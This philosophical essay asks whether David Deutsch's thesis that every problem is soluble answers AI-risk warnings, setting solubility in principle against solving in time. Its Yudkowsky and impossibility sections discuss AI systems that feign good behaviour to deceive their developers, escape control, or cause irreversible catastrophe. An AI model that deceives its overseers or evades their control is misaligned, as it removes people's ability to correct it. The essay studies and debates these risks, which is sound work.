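# Solubility of problems in principle versus solving them in time: what the thesis that every problem is soluble says about AI risk

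## The thesis that every problem is soluble, and the deadline objection

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can solve any problem, given the right knowledge, unless the laws of physics forbid the solution. Some who accept this thesis cite it against warnings that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and they call those warnings pessimism. The obvious reply is that a problem can be soluble and people can still find the solution too late to use it.

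Deutsch gives ordinary words a wide meaning, so the thesis is easy to misread. He uses "evil" for things that need not involve anyone's wickedness. In *The Bright Side*, a magazine extract from the ninth chapter of the book, he counts death from old age and humanity's confinement to one planet as evils. He told the science writer John Horgan that war is another, as Horgan reports in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*. A problem is an obstacle that somebody could overcome with the right knowledge, while a barrier is one that no amount of knowledge would overcome. Deutsch gives the Earth's gravity in the years before the moon landings as an example of a problem that people might mistake for a barrier. The newsletter essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, from Fallible Pieces, gives his tentative formal definition of knowledge as information that causes transformations. Knowledge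 need not be in a mind, so the recipe for a vaccine counts whether a chemist remembers it or the machine that makes the vaccine stores it.

Using the words in that sense, Deutsch states what he calls the principle of optimism in his ninth chapter: "All evils are caused by insufficient knowledge."

He had put the idea more briefly four years earlier, when the website Edge asked its contributors what they were optimistic about. Deutsch (2007), in *About Whether Solutions in General Are Possible*, replied that solutions are always possible. He wrote that no law of physics limits how far humans can improve things, and that not every success brings a hidden harm. He also argued that how people explain failure helps to determine whether they succeed, because people who blame fate stop looking for a solution, while people who think they haven't found it yet have a reason to continue. The 2007 answer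 doesn't discuss time and could easily be read as a promise that problems will be solved, but the 2011 chapter is more careful.

### From physics to optimism

The thesis rests on a short argument about physical law, which *Book Review*, an online summary of the book, quotes in full. Suppose that no law of nature forbids some physical change, such as curing a sick person, yet nobody could ever bring it about, whatever they knew. That permanent failure would itself be a regularity in nature, and a testable one, since anybody could try to break it. Deutsch holds that every regularity in nature has an explanation. The explanation of this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one, so a law would forbid the change after all, which contradicts the supposition. Therefore, either the laws of nature forbid a change, or someone with the right knowledge could achieve it.

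A sceptic can reject the premise that every regularity has an explanation, on the grounds that some facts may have none. According to Fallible Pieces, Deutsch replies that positing something that affects us but that nobody could ever understand is an appeal to the supernatural, on a level with invoking Zeus. He adds that unknowable things would undermine our understanding of everything they affected.

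The principle of optimism requires two premises beyond this argument. The first is that humans can acquire the necessary knowledge, which might lie as far beyond us as trigonometry lies beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch thinks we can acquire it because humans create explanations, and he regards explaining as a general procedure with no built-in ceiling. The second is that no limit imposed by the laws of physics is an evil, since otherwise some evils would have a cause other than ignorance. Deutsch states this second premise as an assumption. It is a large one, but it matters little for AI because the usual warning does not depend on any law of physics that rules out a safe machine.

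A person who worries about AI can therefore accept the whole argument and agree that the problem is soluble in principle, meaning that no law of physics or logic rules out a solution and that some possible knowledge would be enough to bring one about. Solving a problem in time also requires somebody to find the solution and apply it while it can still help.

### Where time enters the thesis

Deutsch's argument from physics concerns changes "to be performed in a given time with given resources", and the time limit can determine whether physics forbids a change. For example, no law forbids getting an answer from a star four light years away within nine years of sending a message, but a reply within seven would require a signal faster than light. Deutsch applies the same condition to evils, saying that either physics forbids eliminating an evil in a given time with the resources at hand, or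 there is a way to do it within those limits. By resources he means wealth, which he defines as the range of physical transformations that someone is capable of causing.

His account of failure includes the same condition. Optimism, he writes, is in the first instance a way of explaining failure, "not prophesying success". When people try to improve something and fail, it is because they "did not know enough, in time", never because the gods are thwarting them or reason has reached its limit. "In time" is a large concession, because the failure would stand even if somebody came to know enough a week later.

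He similarly concedes that some evils are insuperable in the short run, though only parochial ones, meaning those local to a time and place. In the long run, he holds, no evils are insuperable. That is less of a comfort to the people in that time and place than to someone who looks at civilisation from a distance.

Deutsch makes one exception in the chapter that comes close to the deadline objection. He says that there can be no disease for which a cure is impossible to discover, except for certain kinds of brain damage that have dissipated the knowledge that made up the patient's personality. A cure is possible in principle before the damage, but afterwards the information needed to restore the same person no longer exists. Deutsch therefore recognises at least one kind of loss that later knowledge cannot repair.

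Deutsch's best-known illustration also involves a deadline. A prisoner sentenced to death wins a reprieve by promising to teach the king's favourite horse to talk within a year. He explains that a lot can happen in a year, since the king might die or the horse might talk. Deutsch calls him an optimist because he understands that his real problem is a lack of knowledge. The prisoner might find a conjuring trick, a way to escape, or an argument that persuades the king to repeal the law. Each possibility may be unlikely, but there are infinitely many and he needs only one.

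The reasoning is good advice for prisoners, since despair would gain them nothing, but it is a weaker guide to their odds. Even infinitely many possible routes to success can add up to a small chance. If the best route has a one in ten chance of working and each further route has half the chance of the one before, the prisoner's total chance is at most one in five. Deutsch would refuse to do this sum, because the prisoner cannot list ideas that nobody has had yet. But then the prisoner has no ground for confidence either, and Deutsch claims none for him, writing that he "may or may not" get the horse to talk.

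The chapter's other example is President Kennedy's 1962 speech defending the goal of going to the moon within the decade. Deutsch uses it to distinguish hard problems from problems that people are unlikely to solve. Mathematicians may never solve an easy problem because it bores them, while they solve hard ones all the time, sometimes because the difficulty attracts them. He says rational people could expect that the moon mission could succeed without putting a probability on it, since the outcome depended on undiscovered solutions to problems not yet known. This seems right about effort. However, the United States could still have landed on the moon in 1971 after missing its deadline, while the prisoner will be executed if his horse cannot talk by the end of the year.

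Deutsch also expects things to go well, but he keeps that expectation separate from the thesis. When Horgan asked whether he was still as optimistic as when he wrote the book, he first restated the proposition that evils come from a lack of knowledge, which reason and science can supply. He then added that he was "also" optimistic in the sense of expecting progress to continue. In the same interview, he worried about weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people with evil ideologies, and about the lack of any plan to defend against them.

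Some of his readers have made the same distinction about AI. In an online exchange about "friendly" AI titled *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a commenter objected that the principle of optimism implies only that people can reach a good ending if they find out how, not that they will find out.

### Blind optimism, blind pessimism and Popper's duty

Deutsch rejects both blind optimism and blind pessimism. Blind optimism, which his glossary also calls recklessness or overconfidence, means acting as if one knew that the bad outcomes will not happen. Blind pessimism means "avoiding everything not known to be safe", which he identifies with the precautionary principle. He says that nobody seriously advocates either as a universal policy, but that the assumptions behind them creep into people's planning. Alan Forrester quotes this passage in *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle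 Paper* (2019), on his blog Conjectures and Refutations.

In Forrester's summary, the case against precaution is that it assumes present knowledge is basically sound and that danger comes from whatever is new. On this view, present knowledge is also full of mistakes, some of which could destroy a civilisation, and the only protection is to get better and faster at finding errors. Forrester was responding to the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who had defended precaution for what he called ruin problems, where a loss is permanent, as when a gambler loses his whole fortune and can no longer play. Taleb's main example was genetically modified crops. Forrester answered that nature does not guarantee safety, and pointed to the Black Death, which killed between 30 and 60 per cent of Europe's population.

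That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks standing still is safe. But it does not refute Taleb's observation about ruin, since some losses allow no recovery, whether a microbe or an engineer causes them. And a person who says that one particular technology might cause such a loss is not asking anybody to avoid everything not known to be safe.

Deutsch took the idea that optimism is a duty from Karl Popper, the philosopher of science whose work lies behind most of the book. In *The Myth of the Framework*, Popper argues that the future is open and that we share responsibility for it, so our duty is "not to prophesy evil but, rather, to fight for a better world". Deutsch's quotation of the passage differs from the original only in the placing of a comma and a line break, according to Quote Differ's *David Deutsch misquotes Karl Popper's The Myth of the Framework*. The German version, which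 Friedrich (2024) reproduces in the lecture *Antreiber der Demokratie*, gives as the reason that nobody can foretell the future except by luck, and that the good possibilities are as unforeseeable as the bad ones.

Popper said more about this optimism in a 1991 lecture at Eichstätt in Bavaria, published in English as Popper (2008), *Against What May Be Called the Cynical Interpretation of History*. He called himself an optimist who knows nothing about the future and makes no predictions. His optimism referred only to the present, and in particular to his belief that the West was then the best social world that had ever existed. It could give hope and an incentive for the future, because people who have made some things better have shown that doing so again is "not quite impossible", but it gave no assurance. "Humanity can be wiped out tomorrow," he said, thinking of the thousands of hydrogen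 bombs in the former Soviet Union and the megalomaniacs who would be glad to use them.

Popper's duty leaves people free to point out a danger, as he did in the same lecture. He ruled out foretelling the future, whether good or bad. He also claimed less than Deutsch does, since the lecture does not contain the thesis that every problem has a solution. On his slides, Friedrich asked Popper some awkward questions, including whether too much optimism dulls people's ability to criticise and whether a realistic optimist is also obliged to be pessimistic. He linked this last question to the philosopher Zimmerli's phrase about giving priority to the bad prognosis.

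Deutsch also uses "prophecy" as a technical term. He accepts predictions, which draw on what people know now, but objects to prophecies, which depend on knowledge nobody has yet created. In a review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist Michael Berry (2011) retells one of Deutsch's examples. When colour television became popular in the 1970s, a friend of Deutsch's argued that sets needed the rare element europium for their red phosphor, so society would split into those who could afford a set and those who could not. Other kinds of colour display have since appeared, such as liquid-crystal computer screens, and the argument now looks absurd. The friend had made his forecast as though nobody would invent anything. It is harder to say whether an estimate of AI risk makes the same mistake, since new inventions in AI could add to the danger as well as remove it.

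### The AI-risk claim and its deadline

In its simplest form, the AI-risk claim is that AI systems able to cause irreversible harm may arrive before anyone knows how to align them, that is, how to make them reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The claim can be true even if alignment is possible and not unusually hard, because nobody knows when either the dangerous systems or the solution will arrive.

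Most technologies have no such deadline, because engineers can learn from disasters. When a bridge falls, investigators find out why, and engineers avoid the same fault in the next one. The AI-risk claim concerns a system so powerful that nobody could correct its failure afterwards. The deadline is therefore the first use of a system able to cause irreversible catastrophe, sometimes called the first critical try. A sound alignment method discovered a year after such a catastrophe would be of no more use than a cure that reaches Deutsch's patient after the brain damage.

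The worry fits rather well with Deutsch's own philosophy. He holds that knowledge grows by guesswork and the correction of errors, and one of his few moral rules, quoted in *Book Review*, is "Thou shalt not close off the paths for error-correction". An irreversible catastrophe closes off those paths, so someone who accepts his theory of knowledge has a particular reason to care about mistakes from which nobody can learn.

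Deutsch is nonetheless unworried about AI, for reasons separate from the thesis. According to Fallible Pieces, he thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can create new explanations as people do, is possible but will need a breakthrough in philosophy that current approaches will not supply. He considers such a machine a person that could revise its own goals as humans can, so he regards the alignment problem as misconceived. He thinks constraining the machine would be a kind of slavery, liable to provoke the revolt it was supposed to prevent. He also expects moral progress to accompany technical progress, since both depend on open criticism.

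These are claims about minds, morals and the state of the technology. Any of them could be false even if the principle of optimism is true, and a critic could accept them all and still reject the principle. The argument from physics will not become outdated, but a judgement about what current approaches can do may. Fallible Pieces, a mostly sympathetic account, notes that the book tended to underrate the AI advances of the following decade.

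Apart from Deutsch's reasons for calm about AI, two questions remain. One is whether the thesis that every problem is soluble bears on AI risk at all, since people can fail to solve a soluble problem before its deadline. The other is whether people who use the word "pessimism" confuse a forecast with an attitude. The word can mean a high estimate of the probability of a bad outcome, the doctrine that some problems have no solution, or a gloomy disposition. Only the doctrine contradicts Deutsch's thesis.

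Different kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and some bear on only one. Logic can settle what follows from the thesis, and news about AI won't change the result. A mathematical model of a race between a solution and a deadline shows how the chance of success depends on the speed of each, but the speeds have to come from other evidence. History shows how long people took to solve problems after recognising them, though solved problems leave better records than abandoned ones. Observing AI development gives evidence about this particular race, but only about which side has been gaining so far. Forecasts gather what informed people expect, and are useful evidence only if Deutsch is wrong to think that nobody can sensibly assign probabilities to events that depend on future discoveries. Studies of optimism as a trait can show whether people who give high estimates of risk tend to be gloomy,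 but not that their estimates are too high, since a gloomy person may still be right about the odds.

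## Whether solubility in principle implies a solution in time

To get from Deutsch's thesis to reassurance about AI, somebody has to argue from "this problem has a solution" to "we will have the solution when we need it". Written out, that argument contains three claims:

1. For every evil that physics does not make unavoidable, some knowledge would be enough to remove it.
2. For any given time and resources, either physics forbids removing the evil within those limits, or there is a way to remove it within them.
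3. People will find that way and apply it before the deadline.

Deutsch argues for 1 and 2. Reassurance requires 3, which doesn't follow from them, because a way can exist that nobody finds.

Suppose a burglar is trying to open a safe with a million possible combinations. Each attempt takes ten seconds, and the owner will be home in an hour. If the burglar knew the right combination, he could open the safe in ten seconds. But he can make only 360 attempts in an hour, so if he guesses at random without repeating himself, his chance of opening it is 360 in a million, or 0.036 per cent. Trying every combination would take ten million seconds, or nearly 116 days.

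Claim 2 mentions a time limit, so it is easy to misread as a claim that the burglar will finish in time. The limit might cover only the job itself, which takes ten seconds for someone who already knows the combination. Or it might also cover the search for the combination, so that the hour begins with a burglar who has no idea what it is. Even then, the laws of physics allow him to guess right on the first attempt, so there is still a way. On either reading, the claim concerns what could happen, and a burglar who doesn't know the combination is unlikely to succeed within the hour.

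A defender of Deutsch could fairly complain that no sensible burglar works like this. He would listen for clicks, look for a note under the desk, or bring a drill. Deutsch thinks that people make progress by creating explanations, and a good explanation can cut a million possibilities down to three. So the figure of 0.036 per cent has no bearing on the odds for AI. The example only has to show that a solution can exist without anyone finding it, and one burglar who fails is enough to show that. The principle of optimism doesn't settle how fast clever people narrow down the possibilities in a real case, which is a question of fact.

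Deutsch seems to agree. In the interview *David Deutsch* (2022), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that unlimited horizons do "not guarantee that we will get anywhere" and that decline could start tomorrow. He also said he would never call it impossible for humanity to destroy itself, because minds that can think of anything can make any number of wrong choices.

In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)* (2023), hosted by the podcaster Joseph Walker, Deutsch gives an example from his own field. He points out that nobody invented quantum computers in the 1930s, 40s or 50s, although scientists by then had a deep knowledge of both quantum theory and computation. Nobody thought of treating computation as physics until the 1980s. No law of nature prevented the idea from coming earlier, and Deutsch blames the delay on bad philosophy and a scientific culture that had come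 to prefer small steps.

Pinker opened the same conversation by crediting Deutsch with "a rational basis for an expectation of progress". This is fair if it means progress in general. But general progress is compatible with failing to solve a particular problem in time. For example, a patient can die a year before a cure arrives even when medicine is advancing quickly.

Deutsch himself reasons about races against time when he discusses weapons. He told Pinker that nuclear weapons in the hands of Enlightenment countries deter others from using weapons of mass destruction, and that this gives "decades of leeway" to suppress hostile states. Meanwhile, the share of a country's wealth needed to build a bomb keeps falling. Nobody has yet worked out how to spread the Enlightenment to hostile states, and if nobody ever does, he said, "we're doomed". He thinks that problem is soluble, but that there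 is limited time to solve it.

### What Yudkowsky grants

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment, also separates whether a problem is soluble in principle from whether it will be solved in time. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives his reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone. Before the numbered list, he says that none of it "is about anything being impossible in principle". He thinks we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work.

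Yudkowsky illustrates what he means by simple ideas with an example from machine learning. A neural network passes signals through many layers, each of which applies a small function. For decades most researchers used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function. During training, a correction signal travels backwards through the layers, and each layer multiplies it by the slope of the function. The sigmoid's slope is never more than a quarter, so after ten layers the slopes alone reduce the signal to less than a millionth of its original size, and the early layers hardly learn. The replacement, called ReLU, gives zero for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged. Its slope for positive inputs is one, so it does not shrink the signal. Anyone could have written that function down at the start, but it took decades for someone to discover it, test it and persuade everyone else. Yudkowsky fears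 that we will still be using the equivalent of sigmoids when the first dangerous AI system arrives.

Yudkowsky accepts that alignment is soluble in principle. Deutsch's principle implies only that some knowledge would suffice, whereas Yudkowsky thinks ordinary human scientists could find it, given a century and unlimited retries. He would settle for a powerful system with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. But he denies that we are on course to solve the problem "in practice in time on the first critical try".

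Yudkowsky defends the two constraints in that phrase separately. The time limit comes from the spread of hardware and algorithms. He argues that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to, so if the leaders hold back they only postpone the date. He says there is only one try because nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. He thinks either constraint alone would make the problem a threat to humanity by historical standards.

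Yudkowsky admits that people can practise on weaker systems and learn plenty from them. But developers train a system by watching what it does and correcting it, which they can't do with behaviour that kills them. They have to train it while it is too weak to be dangerous and hope that its good behaviour carries over. Some faults may not appear at that stage. For instance, a system might behave well only to deceive its developers, and it would need considerable ability to try. Yudkowsky guesses that if deception appears about as early as a typical fault, about half the alignment problems of a superintelligence will first appear after deception does. Researchers could provoke such faults early in the laboratory, but that helps only if they think of all the important ones and their remedies still work on stronger systems.

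Yudkowsky's figure of one half is a guess that assumes he knows nothing else about the order in which the problems appear. If the faults of weak systems turn out to resemble those of strong ones, developers will have had thousands of tries before the one that counts. A critic could also doubt that a system would become lethal as suddenly as Yudkowsky supposes. But the claim that every problem is soluble is not an objection to his argument, because he grants it from the start.

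### Whether hard means unlikely

The first better reply is Deutsch's distinction between hard problems and unlikely ones, which he applies to saving civilisation as well as to mathematics. This would be a good answer to someone who argued only that alignment is hard and that we will therefore fail. Hard problems attract people, as Kennedy's moon project did.

In the same passage he distinguishes between means and objectives in a way that works less well for AI. Difficulty, he says, always counts against a means but can count in favour of an objective. If two rockets would reach the moon, a sensible engineer builds the easier one, though the country may have chosen to go to the moon partly because it was hard. For some researchers alignment is an objective in this sense, and its difficulty attracts them. But for a company that wants to sell a powerful system, alignment is a means, and the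 harder it is, the greater the temptation to skimp on it.

The engineers on the moon project could also fail and try again. In 1967 a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts during a test, and engineers redesigned the spacecraft. Two crews then flew to the moon and back before anyone tried to land. Kennedy's speech mentioned alloys that nobody had yet invented, and Deutsch holds that nobody could have known the odds of success. But if so, nobody could justifiably have called the odds good either, so his argument removes one reason to expect failure without giving a reason to expect success.

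### Whether one success is enough

The prisoner who promises to teach the king's horse to talk has endless possible ways out and needs only one. Deutsch argues that because the prisoner can't know today what new idea might save him, he mustn't plan on the assumption that it will never exist. That is right, but he mustn't plan on the assumption that it will exist either. Unexpected events could also hurt him. For example, the king might die and his successor might not honor the bargain.

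The prisoner's story may be a poor analogy for AI, because the prisoner needs only one thing to go right. If Yudkowsky is correct that several developers will be able to build a dangerous system within a couple of years of the first, a mistake by any one of them would put humanity in danger. A single discovery would be enough only if every developer used it, or if the first to have it could prevent the others from going ahead without it.

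Walker put a version of this to Pinker, who has argued that people clever enough to build a superintelligence wouldn't be stupid enough to unleash an unaligned one. Walker asked whether we should worry about the most incompetent developer, especially if cutting corners on safety gets you there sooner. Pinker replied that sophisticated systems need large networks of people, who are subject to the ordinary constraints on companies and institutions, so a teenager in a basement won't outdo all the technology companies and governments put together. This addresses the worry about the teenager but is less reassuring about the companies, which are under pressure to cut corners. Pinker also said that we don't know whether defenders will outsmart a malicious person who uses AI to engineer a virus.

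The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white and harmless, but a black one would destroy the civilisation that drew it. If the urn contains a black ball and people keep drawing, they will eventually pick it. Deutsch told Patel that every white ball we take out reduces the number of black ones left, because new knowledge protects us against dangers we haven't met yet. He said an asteroid ten kilometres wide would once have wiped out humanity, but now it would mean higher taxes.

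The reply improves on the urn, since inventions do change the odds of later ones, but they can change them for the worse. A cheap machine for making DNA helps both people who design vaccines and people who design diseases, and which effect is larger depends on the invention. Deutsch doesn't claim otherwise. He told Patel that his view wasn't a law of nature and that the next ball could be the black one, although he thinks any argument that it will be black is fallacious.

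The prisoner had no idea how to make a horse talk. All he did was postpone his deadline by a year, which gave him his chance.

### Whether delay costs more than it gains

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The signatories pointed out that society had paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects. Deutsch refused to sign. In a public post he wrote that the letter seemed to him to propose making nothing whose effects we can't prophesy, beginning by letting totalitarian governments and organised criminals catch up. He expected problems, but saw no reason to think a pause would prevent them. He thought people would face the same problems six months later, only worse, and would have lost six months of benefits and eventually some lives that the technology would have saved. He compared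 the case with Darwin's. He thought Darwin was right that his theory would have profound and unpredictable effects, perhaps even a risk to civilisation, but wrong to delay publishing it.

These objections are serious, but they have nothing to do with whether problems are soluble. A pause is worth having if safety research gains more from the extra months than careless rivals do, which depends on who would stop and what they would do in the meantime. Deutsch assumed that the careful would stop and the careless wouldn't. He may have been right, but that is a judgement about governments and companies. The number of lives lost through delay, like the number at risk, depends on what people have yet to discover, and Deutsch acknowledged that the size of the benefits was unknowable too. The comparison with Darwin is weaker, because Darwin's critics could take as long as they liked to find his mistakes.

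Yudkowsky didn't sign either. He explained in TIME that the letter understated the seriousness of the situation and asked for "too little to solve it", though he thought its moratorium would be better than none.

Deutsch accepts that safety may sometimes have to come first. When Patel asked him about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it, he said he wouldn't want to stop research just because somebody might discover something. But he thought it might be reasonable to study how to make laboratories more secure before doing the experiments. He called this scheduling, meaning deciding which knowledge we need first. Patel then asked about forbidding the existing research until laboratories met a certain standard. Deutsch said this would be reasonable in principle, though he was very suspicious of making every laboratory stop to satisfy one criterion.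 The argument for pausing AI has the same form, since its supporters want people to learn how to control such systems before building them, so his disagreement with them is about the particular case of AI.

*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, an online article in Persuasion, makes a more recent version of the argument against delay. It replies to a call for an international treaty banning superintelligence. The article suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in the usual warning, and claims that this makes the warning much more plausible. It argues that AI might help to deflect an asteroid or design a universal vaccine, so hampering it might block the tools we need to survive.

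Other dangers have deadlines as well. But the test of plausibility doesn't help us weigh these dangers against the danger from AI, because AI could both save many lives and later end them all. We have to ask how soon we need the vaccine and how much safer a delay would make the AI. If a pause postpones a benefit by six months, it will come too late for some people, whereas an irreversible catastrophe would deprive everyone of it permanently. That favours caution if the chance of catastrophe is more than tiny and a delay would reduce it appreciably, but Deutsch doubts that a delay would.

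### Deutsch's reasons for not fearing AI

Deutsch's case against AI doom rests on several other premises, most of which he set out in the conversation with Pinker. The most important concerns timing. He said in 2023 that he saw no sign of AGI on the horizon, though he was sure it would come one day. Walker cited an estimate that about 300 people worked on AI for every one who worked on AGI safety, and asked whether that was the right balance. Deutsch answered that talking about an AGI safety researcher at present was like talking about "a starship safety researcher", because we don't know what technology starships will use and so can't know how they might go wrong. He had gone further in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a recorded talk introduced by the literary scholar Clifford Siskin, where he held that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

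On this view, existing AI is an ordinary technology. The public argues about how safe driverless cars must be, and then engineers meet the standard. Deutsch recalled that a steam locomotive killed a member of parliament on the first day of its public demonstration. No technology is completely safe, but the railways survived and got better. The comparison doesn't extend to the kind of accident in the AI-risk claim, which would leave people unable to improve things afterwards.

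In 2022 Deutsch told Patel that he didn't think we had the technology to end civilisation even if we wanted to. He said a deliberate attempt would be horrific, but some people would survive it and be determined not to repeat it. Deutsch was talking about the technology of 2022, but if the same is true of AI systems, then people would survive a failed first critical try, and the deadline objection fails. This is a much more effective argument against Yudkowsky than the solubility thesis, because it contradicts something he believes.

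Deutsch also distinguishes AI from AGI, and told Patel that no mere AI could have the idea that people would want a smartphone. But a system that couldn't think of the smartphone could still do irreversible harm if it were good enough at finding weaknesses in software or designing a virus. The AI-risk claim depends on what a system can cause, so it could be true of a system that Deutsch wouldn't call creative.

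Deutsch's next premise is that an AI couldn't race ahead of us suddenly. Pinker had argued that knowledge would be the bottleneck, since a machine can gather it only as fast as the world allows. Deutsch agreed, and added that a runaway AI would have to improve its own hardware, which requires scientific experiments that "can't be done instantaneously, no matter how fast it thinks". When Pinker repeated the point to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, Alexander disputed it in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He wrote that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will pass us. But his argument is about how intelligent the systems will get, and even a very intelligent system might still have to wait for its experiments.

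Yudkowsky's essay answers more directly, arguing that a very intelligent system would need less evidence than we do. In theory, each bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question, can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. If the burglar could ask yes-or-no questions about the combination and get true answers, twenty would be enough to pick it out of a million, since twenty doublings give slightly more than a million. Real experiments are rarely so informative, and some take years whoever designs them. So Deutsch is right that there is a limit on speed, but nobody knows where it lies. A system doesn't have to improve instantaneously to become dangerous before people know how to align it, only faster than they do.

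He also argues that no AGI could leave us behind for good, because if better hardware speeds up its thinking, "we can use that very computer", as he told Patel, to speed up our own. Patel doubted that anyone could expand the human brain so easily. This argument has the same gap as the one about the safe. Perhaps no law of physics forbids people from upgrading themselves to match a machine, but an upgrade that arrives ten years after the machine won't help during those ten years.

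The remaining premise is about an AGI's character. Deutsch thinks that an AGI would be a person, and that enslaving one could provoke the revolt he regards as the most plausible route to disaster. Pinker asked why a machine should mind being a slave, since a system's goals are independent of its intelligence, and a thermostat has a goal without wanting to be free. Deutsch answered that in 1900 nobody looking for a way to generate a great deal of electricity would have thought of the uranium atom, so a machine whose makers had confined it to the ideas that seemed relevant then would never have discovered nuclear power. He holds that the same goes for values, because a creative system constantly has to choose between conflicting aims and will get stuck if it can't change its values. Pinker could see why such a machine needed unlimited access to knowledge but not why it needed unlimited freedom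 over its goals, and the uranium example seems to support only the point about knowledge.

If Deutsch is right, we can make an AGI safe by bringing it up as a member of society. He concedes that we have no foolproof way of doing this with children, but says we are very good at it, since at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. That would be at most about eighty people in a world of eight billion. We can live with that many as long as none of them can do anything irreversible, and the dispute is over whether the same would be true of AGIs. The podcast *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* discusses the question at length because its host was puzzled by Deutsch's view that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans.

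Even on this hopeful account, lawmakers would have to act before the first AGI existed. Deutsch told Pinker that when we are on the brink of discovering AGI it will be "imperative to tweak our laws", including those about education, so that AGIs don't become enemies of civilisation. He said that creating an AGI without giving it the means to join our society would be a crime against humanity as well as against the AGI. He guesses that lawmakers will act in time, partly because the AGI's creators will have a stake in society and will know they are doing something new.

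None of these premises is the principle of optimism, and Deutsch's followers don't always rely on it either. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* describes how Deutsch's work changed the mind of a writer who had believed for about a decade that AI was humanity's greatest threat. The writer credits Deutsch's ideas about universality, creativity and knowledge, and thinks the AI-safety movement's error lies in its philosophy of knowledge, prediction and personhood. Part of the disagreement is over whether anyone can forecast events that depend on future knowledge.

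### Claims that alignment is impossible

Deutsch's thesis contradicts the views of some people whose arguments about AI don't depend on a shortage of time. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that humans will not be able to control an AI much more intelligent than themselves, and that more research won't change this. The AI-safety organiser Remmelt Ellen argues that machines able to maintain and reproduce themselves would gradually reshape the world to suit machines, and that no control system could keep up with all the ways this might happen.

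Deutsch argues that a theory that something is impossible must explain why. Patel asked whether he had a strong reason to reject explanations of why certain problems, such as how matter gives rise to consciousness, must be insoluble. Deutsch replied that no experiment could refute them. But Patel also couldn't have proved that a robot with a prepared script hadn't replaced him a minute earlier, and it would still have been silly to believe it. Deutsch said mathematicians have met his requirement by proving that almost all mathematical propositions are undecidable. He accepts the proof but questions what it implies, since people could understand a law of physics that contained an undecidable function even if they couldn't always calculate with it.

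Impossibility results about AI deserve the same treatment. A standard one comes from the theory of computation. Suppose a checker could inspect any program and correctly determine whether it will ever do some forbidden thing, such as deleting a certain file. We could then use it to find out whether any harmless program eventually finishes or runs for ever. We would write a new program that runs the harmless one and deletes the file if it finishes, and the checker's result for the new program would answer the question. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for every program, so the checker cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial fact about what programs do, and whether a program is aligned would presumably be one of those facts.

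This proof falls under the exception for what logic forbids, so nobody will ever build the universal safety checker, however much they learn. But that checker had to work on every possible program. An engineer needs only one safe system and a good reason to believe it is safe, and can discard any design they can't verify. Many programs are easy to verify, such as one that prints a greeting and stops. The theorem therefore leaves open whether somebody can build a particular safe machine.

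One of Yampolskiy's arguments has a similar weakness. A machine ordered to disobey can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction, so no machine can follow every order. The proof is sound, and it rules out control in the sense of perfect obedience to every order. But it is hardly a reason to expect a catastrophe, because no human employee could follow that order either.

Ellen's argument is about how self-reproducing machines would evolve, and logic alone can't settle it, but it does offer the kind of explanation Deutsch asks for. A critic can answer that machines needn't drift the way animals do, because designers can make copying errors in digital systems as rare as they choose if they devote enough resources to it. Ellen would have to show that the drift happens anyway, through the effects machines have on their surroundings, and that no possible monitoring could catch it.

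Results about how much computation a task needs would be more troubling. Every real computer has a finite memory, so Turing's proof doesn't strictly apply to it, and in principle one could check its behaviour by going through all its possible states. For a large system this would take far longer than the universe has existed. Deutsch gave Patel the similar example of finding the shortest route through a list of cities, and said there are many instances that we couldn't solve in the age of the universe. If somebody proved that verifying any sufficiently powerful AI was that hard, then physics would forbid it in the time available. That would satisfy claim 2, since Deutsch allows for limits of this kind, but it would be very bad news for anyone hoping to align the AI by verifying it.

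The thesis also counts against fatalism, the view that nothing anyone does will make a difference. If no law forbids a solution, looking for one isn't futile. This argument has less force against Yudkowsky, who believes we would succeed with enough time and retries.

Even if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can control such a machine, Deutsch's principle would still hold, because people could avoid the evil by not building the machine, and no law of physics compels them to build it. The scarce knowledge would be how to get every capable government and company to hold back and how to check that they had. Yudkowsky thinks that agreement among the powerful actors would only postpone the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. Deutsch told Walker that bad actors won't obey moratoria if they stand to gain a military advantage. People would have to solve that problem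 before the first such machine was running.

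## Models of a race between a solution and a deadline

People need the missing knowledge before the deadline, whether it is a method of alignment or a way to get every developer to hold back. The simplest way to estimate their chances is to treat the solution and the deadline as two random events and calculate how likely the solution is to come first.

Each event has a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Let the solution arrive at rate s and the deadline at rate d. Suppose s is 0.1 a year and d is 0.2 a year, both rates stay constant, and neither event affects the other. The average wait is then ten years for the solution and five for the deadline. Without a deadline, the solution would be certain to arrive eventually, because the chance that it has not arrived after t years is e^(−st), which is below 1 per cent after fifty years and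 keeps falling towards zero.

With a deadline, the solution must arrive first. In any short interval before either event, the chance that the solution arrives is s times the length of the interval, and the chance that the deadline arrives is d times the length. The odds that the solution comes first are therefore s to d, so the chance of being in time is s/(s + d). In the example, that is 0.1/0.3, or one in three.

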